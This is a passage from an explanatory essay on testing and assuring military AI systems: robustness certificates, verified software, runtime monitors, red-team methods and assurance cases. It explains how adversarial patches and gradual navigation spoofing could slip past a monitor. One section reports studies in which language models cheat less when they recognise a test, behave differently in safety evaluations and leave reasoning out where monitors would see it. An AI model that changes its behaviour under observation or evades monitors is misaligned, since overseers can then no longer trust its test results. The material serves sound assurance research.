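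*PatchCleanser* (2022), by Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal, uses masks instead. The defender covers parts of the image in turn, with the masks arranged so that at least one must hide the whole patch. If the model gives the right answer under every pair of masks, no single patch can change the outcome. On ImageNet, the method correctly classified about 84% of untouched images and certified about 62% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The result is impressive compared with ordinary smoothing, and it defends against an attack that an enemy could carry out with a printed patch.

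The guarantee still depends on knowing the maximum size and number of patches. Two patches of the size in the voting example could touch 80 bands, so the right answer would need at least 193 of the 224 votes. Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle isn't a patch in this sense.

Small targets are another problem for the drone. ImageNet photographs tend to show one large object, so a model can recognise a dog with part of it covered, but a tank might fill only 1% of a patrol drone's frame. Any mask big enough to hide a patch of that size can also hide the tank, and no model can then give the right answer under every mask. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which adapts the idea to models that draw boxes, could certify far fewer objects when the patch was on the object, where an enemy trying to hide a tank would naturally put it, than when the patch was far away.

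### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works at Australia's defence research organisation, argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They accept the mathematics but object that users will assume a certificate guarantees more than it does.

A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, but that answer may already be wrong. Suppose a patterned tarpaulin makes the drone's model overlook a tank, and 99% of the noisy copies are also classified as "no armoured vehicle". The formula then gives R ≈ 1.16, the same as it would for a right answer. Cullen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that gives the same answer to every image and so would get a worthless certificate every time.

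Researchers avoid this problem in the laboratory because they know the correct label for every test image, but a drone operator has no such labels. If a certificate appears beside a box on the screen, the operator may take it as confirmation that the box is right or that nobody has tampered with the scene, even though the certificate shows neither.

An attacker can also choose a kind of change that the certificate does not cover. Rotating a picture slightly may change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, even though the picture looks almost the same to a person. Certificates can also help attackers, because anyone who sees them learns where searching for an attack is pointless. Cullen and colleagues therefore want developers to show certificates only to trusted users.

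They also discuss the reply that a limited guarantee is better than none and that technical users understand its limits. They answer that a false sense of security can lead organisations to neglect other protections, and that the people who approve a system are often not technical users. This is a real danger in military procurement, where "certified" sounds conclusive, but it is mainly a reason to describe certificates properly. A test report could say that the model was correct and certified for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and add that turning one pixel white can exceed that radius.

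Used in that way, certificates give a minimum accuracy on labelled test images that no attacker can reduce while staying within the bound, even with a new method. This is most useful where something else limits the attacker to small changes. Cullen and colleagues also think the absence of a certificate is useful information. If the model classifies noisy copies of a frame differently, the software could send the frame to a person for review, although this check would not catch a confident mistake.

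### Where there is no comparable certificate

Both smoothing and patch certificates assume an original image that an attacker can alter only within a set limit. With a decoy, there is no original image. If the decoy is a wooden rocket launcher in a field, the camera records it accurately. The model misidentifies it because of what it is made of, which may not be visible. A certificate could guarantee that the model will keep calling it a launcher if a few pixels change, but that would not correct the error. A second sensor that responds to heat or metal might help, until the enemy adds a heater or some sheet metal.

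A certificate covers only the changes to an input that the defender defined in advance, so it does not cover unforeseen attacks. A certificate for small changes to an image of a walking person would not have covered the Marines who somersaulted towards DARPA's robot or hid under a cardboard box. Developers could now add somersaults to the training data, but they could never list every way to approach a robot.

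Free-form language is harder still to certify, because there is no good measure of distance between meanings. Removing the word "not" from an order reverses it, while a complete rewording may preserve its meaning. Researchers have built certificates for text that count edits instead, and these can show that a classifier's answer will stay the same if a few words are changed. They do not cover a file that an enemy plants, because the enemy writes all of it rather than editing a few words of someone else's text.

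Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tries to prove that no set of guardrails for a language model can be complete. He works at NIST and was lead author of its report on adversarial machine learning. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. He shows that any checking program will be unable to verify some true statement about a forbidden prompt, and concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

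The conclusion does not follow from the proof. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that could print the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. For example, a filter that blocked everything would be useless, but it would stop every harmful prompt.

Vassilev's more practical argument is stronger. Like David C, he doubts that a finite set of rules can cover endless rewordings, and he adds that modern models accept inputs so long that nobody could test every possible one. The same words can also be innocent or hostile. A line in a captured inventory that describes some files as duplicates might be a clerk's honest note or an attempt to keep those files out of the summary. No filter, however good, could distinguish the two from the sentence alone.

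He recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and adding rules against them. This makes old attacks less useful, but the results of Nasr and colleagues give little reason to expect the search to end. A guarantee that the headquarters agent will never send a message outside the building has to come from software that blocks such messages whatever the model writes.

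## What hack-resistant software guarantees

Software that blocks an agent's messages gives little protection if an intruder can switch it off or a bug lets some messages through. Testing can find such bugs but can't show that none remain. For small, important programs, engineers can use formal verification instead. They write a precise specification of what the program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input.

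### How a proof works

One control on the patrol drone's hazard list was to number each command and reject repeats. The specification might be that the drone never obeys the same command number twice. Suppose the code stores the highest number it has accepted so far, L. When command n arrives, the code

accepts it only if n > L, and then sets L = n.

L can only go up, so once the drone has accepted command n, L is always at least n and the drone will reject n if it arrives again. This argument covers every possible sequence of commands, including ones no tester would think to try. Proofs about real software can have many thousands of steps, and a separate program checks each step.

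The argument assumes that L keeps its value. If a power cut resets L to zero, an enemy who recorded yesterday's release command can replay it. The specification is also too weak, because a drone that ignored every command would satisfy it. Engineers would have to add a requirement that the drone obey new, valid commands.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing it took two person-years, proving it correct took 11, and improving the proof tools took another nine. The proof shows that the code follows its specification, and that a program running on a properly configured seL4 system cannot read or change another program's data without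 permission.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the project takes on trust, including about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code. The project also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. The proof does not cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long another program takes.

A test of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, shows that verified software tends to fail in places its proof does not cover. John Regehr's team tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in a part that its developer had not verified and in its model of the hardware. In six years of computing time, the team found no bugs in the verified part, although it found bugs in every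 other compiler it tested.

### The quadcopter and the helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether verified software could protect real vehicles. Its two aircraft were a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

A red team of professional hackers first had six weeks of access to the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team took over the quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour.

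The developers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in a restricted language that rules out common memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for data. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually act on any valid message that reached it. The hackers, who could attack only by radio, got another six weeks with the complete source code and failed to break in.

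For the next, harder test, the developers put seL4 on the mission computer, which handles communications and the camera, and divided it into isolated partitions. One partition ran unverified camera software on Linux. They gave the red team full administrator control of that partition, as though an attack on it had already succeeded. The red team destroyed the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight on either aircraft.

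In February 2017 the team repeated this in flight, with a safety pilot aboard the helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that attacks from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. Boeing's own engineers had done most of the conversion, so the method did not require verification researchers to write every line.

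DARPA's *HACMS*, an online case study, states that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". The red team's final report, Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), reports an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack but adds that vulnerabilities remained. The red team got one aircraft to leave its permitted area because the specification did not match what its designers wanted. They could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software modelled braking poorly. Communications weaknesses remained because the programme had ruled much of that subject out of scope. Engineers who misused the tools could also believe they had guarantees they lacked. The two accounts are compatible only if "hacked" means breaking into the verified software or out of a partition.

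Much of the helicopter's software was never verified. Its flight computer kept a commercial operating system, and the developers relied on the mission computer to shield it from the outside world. No single proof covered the whole aircraft.

The programme excluded physical attacks, which is a serious gap for a patrol drone that may crash behind enemy lines. An enemy who recovers one and reads its software gains little, because the red team had the source code and still failed. A working cryptographic key would help the enemy much more. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft, and saw no straightforward protection if an attacker took over that user's identity.

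Adoption since then has been uneven. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, credits HACMS with prompting a clause in a US defence act that required the Pentagon to study such methods. DARPA has applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems* lists a secure communication device based on seL4 that several defence forces use, but it also describes such software as "unhackable", which is more than the proofs support. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported that its team in PROVERS, a later DARPA programme, had completed an initial integration of seL4 with its drone mission software.

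### The usual state of weapon software

Most weapon programmes have had more basic problems. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO, reviewed tests of weapons under development from 2012 to 2017. In one test, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had never changed the default passwords on commercial software, so testers looked them up online.

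One programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. When testers forced another system to reboot, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. A third system's intrusion alarm was always red, so its operators had stopped paying attention to it.

Programme officials often told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity test. Others objected that testers received more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations answered that a real enemy could spend months or years on an attack, while one test team had only 41 hours. GAO deliberately chose which programmes to interview, so its examples do not show how common each problem was. The examples still show that a verified kernel would have solved only part of the problem, because an attacker who logs in with a default password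 looks like an authorised user.

The latest figures are in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Of 12 systems that it assessed for survivability, DOT&E judged six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The lower ratings were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had judged only 30% of systems survivable. This may be an improvement, but if the true rate were still 30%, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that six or more of 12 systems would pass. The ratings also cover physical attack, and the cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems.

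Outsiders may find it harder to follow the trend from now on. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the loss of nearly 100 civilian posts has limited the test office's oversight. The remaining staff have more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise. POGO, a government watchdog, says the office cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152 in 2025, although the office itself counted 173 that September. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure, but POGO thinks it breaks the law.

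### AI that finds flaws and writes proofs

AI has made searching for software flaws much cheaper. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and 18 real ones. Models have improved a great deal since, so these numbers probably understate what is possible in 2026. An enemy with a copy of a weapon's software can run agents on it day and night, which makes the 41 hours that one test team had an even less realistic simulation of an attack. The Pentagon can run the same search and has the advantage of the source code, but finding more flaws would help little if a programme fixes only one in 20.

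AI can also write proofs. The task suits it because the checking program rejects faulty proofs, however plausible they look, so nobody has to trust the model. Daniel Vaughan's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment by Tobias Philipp in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision. The proof tool confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. Supervising the agent took about 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the code by hand would have. At the same ratio, the 11 person-years of proof behind seL4 would shrink to three to seven person-months, although one experiment on different software is weak evidence for that estimate.

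The proofs missed several critical defects in Philipp's software. A proof tool checks code against a specification, so faster proofs do not help when the specification omits a requirement.

gentic.news reports that another system, Stepwise, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. People had already worked out which theorems to prove, which is a large part of the job on a new program. As late as May 2026, Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, still described verified code as too expensive for most production software. That may change quickly, and if it does, writing the right specification will become the main difficulty.

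### A wrong answer, faithfully delivered

Suppose the patrol drone's software is fully verified except for the image model. The developers have proved that the model file is the one they signed, that every box on the screen comes from the model, and that the drone releases its munition only on the operator's command. The model then mistakes an ambulance for a target, with a score of 0.93. The verified software draws the box in the right place and sends it over an encrypted link, and the operator orders a strike, all without violating any of the properties the developers proved.

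To prove the model correct, someone would have to define "armoured vehicle" in terms of pixels. The definition would have to include a tank half hidden behind a barn and filmed at dusk through a dirty lens, but exclude an ambulance with the same outline. Nobody can write such a definition, so the problem is more basic than the one the seL4 project warns about, that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Certificates for models avoid this problem only because they don't require the model's answer to be right.

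### A monitor that can overrule the model

Engineers can still specify some limits on what the drone does with its answers. In runtime assurance, a small verified monitor checks the behaviour of a complicated component that nobody can verify, and a simple backup takes over before that component breaks a limit. In the last phase of HACMS, both aircraft had a monitor that kept them inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera that arrived with malware could make the helicopter leave its permitted area. The seL4 kernel protected the monitor from tampering.

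The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose the drone flies straight towards the boundary at speed v, the monitor takes τ seconds to react, the drone can brake at a rate a, and its position may be wrong by up to e metres. The monitor should step in when the reported distance to the boundary falls to

vτ + v²/(2a) + e.

A drone flying at 20 metres a second, with a half-second reaction time, braking of 4 metres per second squared and a possible position error of 10 metres, must start braking 10 + 50 + 10 = 70 metres from the boundary. If a tailwind and a heavy munition reduce the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 90 metres to stop and will cross the boundary by 10 to 30 metres, even though the monitor's code still matches its specification. A similarly poor braking model caused the ground vehicle's crashes in Draper's tests.

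For the patrol drone, a monitor could enforce limits such as these:

| Limit | Harm it prevents | What the monitor must know |
|---|---|---|
| No flight outside the patrol area | A strike on a town beyond the area | True position |
| One munition per operator command | Extra strikes after a single decision | Which commands are genuine |
| No release after the patrol ends | A lost drone striking hours later | True time |

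None of these limits stops a strike on an ambulance inside the patrol area during the patrol. The monitor cannot tell an ambulance from an enemy carrier unless it contains its own image model, which nobody could verify either. It also cannot make the model detect a tank it has missed. A smaller area reduces the number of people a wrong box can endanger. The monitor could also block strikes near the listed coordinates of hospitals and schools, but this protects them only if the list is correct. Such a rule would not have protected the school in Minab if military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

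### If the position is false

The monitor keeps the *reported* position inside the permitted area. The true position is also inside only if the error stays below e. An enemy who uses false navigation signals to shift the reported position by three kilometres can therefore let the drone fly up to three kilometres past the boundary without the monitor detecting a violation. The enemy can also make a drone well inside the area appear to be outside, so the monitor turns it back or lands it.

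One defence is to compare the satellite position with an estimate from the drone's motion sensors, which need no outside signal, but these estimates drift. If a sensor overstates acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t², or 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Suppose the monitor compares the two positions every minute, allows a difference of 18 metres and then restarts its estimate from the satellite position. It would catch a sudden jump of 100 metres, but an enemy who shifts the position by 12 metres a minute could stay within the allowance and move it 360 metres in half an hour.

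*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) likewise describes an attack that threatens drones relying on only the HACMS approach or only runtime monitoring. Comparing the camera's view with a stored map would give the monitor another estimate of the drone's position, although smoke or snow could make the ground hard to match. The monitor could also block weapon release while the estimates disagree. This would prevent a strike even when the drone's position is unknown, but only if the monitor detects the disagreement.

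## Testing against a thinking opponent

Ordinary patrols would almost never reveal that an enemy can slowly shift the drone's reported position without alerting the monitor. To find such weaknesses before an enemy does, armed forces use a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf.

### How a red-team test runs

The testers and the programme first agree on a threat model. For the patrol drone, it might describe an enemy unit that wants to hide its tanks and has recovered one crashed drone. The unit can reach the ground under the patrol route and interfere with radio signals, but it cannot reach the factory or the training data. If they leave this until after the test, they will argue about whether a successful attack counts, as some programme officials GAO interviewed did.

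They then set the attackers' budget and access. Four people might get six weeks, $50,000 and one captured drone. Repeating the test at several levels of access shows which secrets are worth protecting. If an attack works on 60% of passes when the team has the model's weights and on 55% when it doesn't, hiding the weights achieves little. If it works on only 5% without the weights, a device that wipes a crashed drone's memory may be the programme's best investment.

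The team also has to be free to adapt. A test that replays published attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, as the failure of prompt sandwiching against adaptive attacks showed. The attackers should see the result of each attempt, change their approach and try again until time or money runs out.

Cyber, electronic and physical attacks belong in the same test because they can work together when each fails alone. Suppose the drone descends to 25 metres when it loses its radio link, and a printed sheet hides a tank only from below 30 metres. A team that tests the sheet at the normal patrol height finds no effect. Another team jams the radio, but the lower-flying drone still detects every tank, so that team also reports no effect. If jamming forces the drone down on 60% of patrols and the sheet then works half the time, an enemy who combines the two hides the tank on 30% of patrols.

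After the programme fixes what the team found, the team repeats the old attack and uses its knowledge of the fix to look for a new one. Someone should also rerun the ordinary tests, in case the fix has reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### What to report

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts and the rate for an untailored object, such as a plain sheet of the same size.

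The effort needed for a first success is often more useful, because a commander can compare it with the effort an enemy could make. Suppose five teams attack the drone separately. Four succeed, after 12, 30, 45 and 110 hours, and the fifth gives up after 200. Leaving out the fifth team gives an average of 49 hours, but the true average is at least 79. The report should record the fifth result as "more than 200 hours" and give the median, 45 hours, which doesn't depend on how long that team would have needed.

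An attack's effect on the mission can be much larger or smaller than its effect on the model. A patch that works on only some video frames may not affect the mission at all. But a driverless truck might have to cover 10 kilometres at 5 metres a second, stopping for a minute whenever it detects an obstacle. Ten false obstacles, each lasting one second of video, would make fewer than one frame in 200 wrong, yet they would add ten minutes to a 33-minute trip and cut the truck's average speed by 23%.

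### What GARD produced

DARPA's earlier programme on deceptive attacks, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began around 2020. Its most lasting products are probably testing tools rather than guarantees of robustness. One is Armory, software that runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions so that teams can compare results. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places. Google researchers contributed teaching material. DARPA made these resources public in 2021 and later passed the work to the Pentagon's chief AI office.

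These tools make it harder for a developer to test only against a weak attack and then report success. But most of them operate on images and models, so they cannot show whether soldiers could get a patch into position, keep it clean and make it work against a moving vehicle's cameras.

### SABER

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which announced the programme that followed, begins with this gap. Earlier experiments usually gave attackers the model's weights and full control of its inputs, so their results are an upper limit on what an attack might achieve in the field. The Pentagon has an established process for testing weapons against hackers but none for testing their AI components against attack.

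SABER is building a red team to develop such a process, using autonomous ground vehicles and helicopter-type drones that forces could deploy within one to three years. The 24-month plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the team tries to slow a ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise has four field experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists each experiment as lasting at least seven days.

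The announcement says the attackers will start with no passwords, no planted backdoors and no copy of the weights. The FAQ says the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box down to "hidden-box". The ground vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so a pattern that fools one camera may not slow the vehicle at all. The attackers can try to poison the retraining data, but DARPA does not promise that the other side will train on it.

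Attacks have to work through the AI. Breaking into the vehicle to alter the model's weights counts, but taking over the steering directly does not. This keeps the experiment focused, although a real enemy would be willing to take over the steering. SABER also leaves out language models, so its results will be of little use in assessing the headquarters agent. The red team will give the system's developers feedback, but defence, including fixing the weaknesses, is outside the programme.

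#### Scoring the red team

DARPA scores the attackers with a formula:

score = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that reflect how much each matters. The choice of weights can reverse the ranking, as three hypothetical attacks show:

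| Attack | P | T | C | Score with equal weights of 1/3 | Score with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Halve performance fairly cheaply | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Nearly stop the vehicle, slowly and expensively | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

With equal weights, staying at home is the best of the three. DARPA presumably won't choose equal weights, but it says the weights may differ between the two exercises. Anyone reading the results will therefore need to see P, T and C separately.

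DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that it wants to test whether a red team with the new tools assesses battlefield systems better than a team without them. The target is for the team's score to be 40% higher by month nine than in month one, when the team uses only existing tools. By month nine the attackers will have had three earlier attempts at the system, so some of the improvement could come from practice rather than the new tools. A second team with equal practice and only the old tools would separate the two effects. The score also measures the attackers' progress rather than the vehicle's safety.

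#### Contracts and results

Three known awards total about $12.6 million. The defence company BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists another award that month, of $4.7 million, without naming the contractor. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

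There seem to be no public results as of early December 2026. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but if the 24 months began with the February 2026 contracts, the first exercise will run until about February 2027 and the second until November 2027. Even then, the public may not see much, because participants need Secret clearances and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says the exercises should be more than "one-off verifications". DARPA hopes other organisations will take over the method, including DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. DOT&E has since lost staff.

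### What a failed attack shows

A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that the team did not succeed with the means and time it had. Patrols without failures support a stronger claim about ordinary use, but the attacks a red team tried are not a random sample of those an enemy might try next.

Imagine 1,000 possible tarpaulin designs, one of which hides a tank every time while the other 999 never do. A team that tries 50 at random has a 95% chance of missing the one that works. Its 50 failures would let it claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 6% of designs work, and the claim would be true. It would also be useless to a tank-hunting unit facing an enemy who has found the right design. In symbols, if s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, random trials estimate

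the average of s(a) over all attacks,

but a well-informed enemy can achieve

the maximum of s(a) over the attacks within reach.

Random trials, however many, cannot put a useful upper bound on the maximum effect without a further assumption, such as that similar designs have similar effects. Certificates and proofs provide such bounds, but only for the changes they cover.

A skilled team doesn't choose its attacks at random, so its failure to break a system is better evidence of robustness than the failure of 50 blind attempts. How much better depends on the team's skill, which an assessor can partly check by planting known weaknesses. If the assessor plants ten and the team finds eight of them along with 12 real ones, it has probably found about 80% of the real ones too, which would mean 15 in all, with three still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the real weaknesses are no harder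 to find than the planted ones. That may not hold for kinds of weakness nobody has thought of, because the assessor can't plant them.

A report of a passed test should therefore state how much effort the attackers made, for example "four people with the model's weights and a captured drone failed to hide a tank in six weeks". A commander can use that, although it loses value as attack tools improve.

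### Models that recognise tests

Unlike the drone's image model, a language model may behave differently in a test than in a war, because it can pick up clues in the text that it is being tested.

The effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. In an earlier experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, removing thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning also raised its rate of covert actions, from 13.2%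 to 24.2%, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*.

Models don't always behave better in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The right explanation and a wrong one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. An assessor therefore can't correct for the gap by subtracting a few points from every test score.

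Developers do not always publish how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's reviewers linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company gave little or no estimate of the overall effect on the model's behaviour.

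Test recognition also reduces the number of trials that count as evidence. If the headquarters agent completes 2,995 test tasks without a serious failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, only about 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Those 300 can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100 but not one above 1 in 1,000, and the tester may not know which 300 they are.

Testers usually look for signs that a model has recognised a test in the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this is becoming less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute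 expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving things out of it when told to, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A transcript that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognise one.

More realistic tests help. AISI built a simulated workplace for coding agents that substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular test, so an assessor could discard the tests they recognise most easily. For the headquarters agent, the best option may be to run it on real reports alongside the staff for a few months without letting anyone act on its advice. This would still not show how the agent behaves in a war, because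 the reports would come from peacetime.

A red team should also treat the agent's beliefs about testing as something an enemy can attack. The enemy could write in a captured inventory that the files belong to an exercise, or that the exercise is about writing short summaries. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that a false claim about the purpose of the exercise could do more damage than a false claim that it is only an exercise.

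## Deciding whether to field the system

Someone has to sign an approval before soldiers can use the patrol drone. By then the programme has a hazard list, a count of clean patrols, a red-team report and some proofs about the software. Each covers a different danger under different assumptions, so engineers can't simply add them up. They combine them in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

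### A short case for the drone

British forces have long used a version of this method. Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety standard for contractors, calls for a safety case. An assurance case has the same form but can also cover security and performance. The writer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A hypothetical case for the drone could fit on one page:

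| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without enemy interference, a serious failure, such as a target box around an ambulance, occurs on fewer than one patrol in 1,000. No attack known to the testers causes one. |
| Conditions of use | Daylight, no snow, at least 60 metres up, inside a strip with no civilian traffic, with the tested version of the model |
| Evidence on faults | 2,995 clean patrols under these conditions; proofs that the drone never obeys a command twice and never releases its munition without one |
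| Evidence on attacks | Four people had the model's weights and a captured drone for six weeks. Printed sheets on a lorry's roof produced a target box on 9 of 60 passes below 40 metres and on none of 60 passes above 60 metres. |
| Remaining doubt | Wartime patrols may differ from the tests; an enemy may find a better attack; the training data may contain a backdoor; operators may stop checking the boxes |

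The clean patrols can be used to estimate a failure rate, but the red team's work provides only a record of what it tried. By the trial-count formula, 60 failed attacks in a row rule out attack success rates above about 5%, and only for the printed sheets used in those attacks. The height limit, which came from the red team's results, also required a software change so that jamming no longer makes the drone descend within range of the sheets.

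Small doubts accumulate. Suppose the assessor sees a 5% chance that the test patrols were unrepresentative, a 10% chance that an enemy will find an attack the team missed, and a 5% chance of a backdoor. The chance that at least one of these is true is no more than

5% + 10% + 5% = 20%,

however the doubts are related. A case can therefore rest on pieces that each look solid and still have a one in five chance of being wrong. The percentages are judgements, but writing them down at least lets a reviewer argue with them.

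An assurance case can also look complete and be badly wrong. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 men aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The people who prepared the case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and the contractor left more than 40% of the listed hazards open. A drone programme could easily make the same mistake, since the people who write the case usually want the drone to enter service. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for reasons the case's claim is false and to publish, at least inside the ministry, the ones it could not rule out.

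### Making a weak claim defensible

The drone's claimed failure rate of 0.1% would be false over a whole year, because failures over snow would raise the overall rate to about 6%. Grounding it when there is snow brings the rate back to 0.1% without changing the model. Limiting use in this way is often the cheapest safety measure available, and a programme can adopt it in an afternoon.

Units have to obey it, though. Of 100 planned patrols, 20 would be over snow, with a 30% chance of failure on each. If a unit breaks the rule for just one of the 20, it flies 81 patrols with an expected

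80 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.38

serious failures, or about 0.47% of patrols, nearly five times the claimed rate. A unit that expects an attack in January will be strongly tempted to break it. Software that refuses to arm the drone over snow would be more dependable than a line in the manual, although it would need its own test of whether it can recognise snow.

Some limits depend on information from outside the drone. A limit such as "no civilian traffic" is reliable only if somebody keeps the map up to date, and outdated records seem to have been the main problem at Minab.

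An enemy may also learn the drone's limits. If it never flies in snow, enemy tanks can move after a snowfall. The restriction protects ambulances but leaves a gap in the patrol that headquarters needs to cover another way. The assurance case should describe this gap, because an official who reads only the failure rate might assume that the drone watches the road all winter.

### American, British and allied rules

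The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). No updated text seems to have appeared in public since that January 2023 version. The directive makes the armed services responsible for realistic testing, whichever procurement route a weapon takes. It requires any AI in the weapon to be resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief and sets no maximum failure rate itself.

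Many autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and from a similar group before fielding. The patrol drone is exempt as a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which it picks targets itself. Some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision are also exempt. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures can trigger a new review. These factors are similar to the conditions of use in an assurance case. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

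A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain it, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

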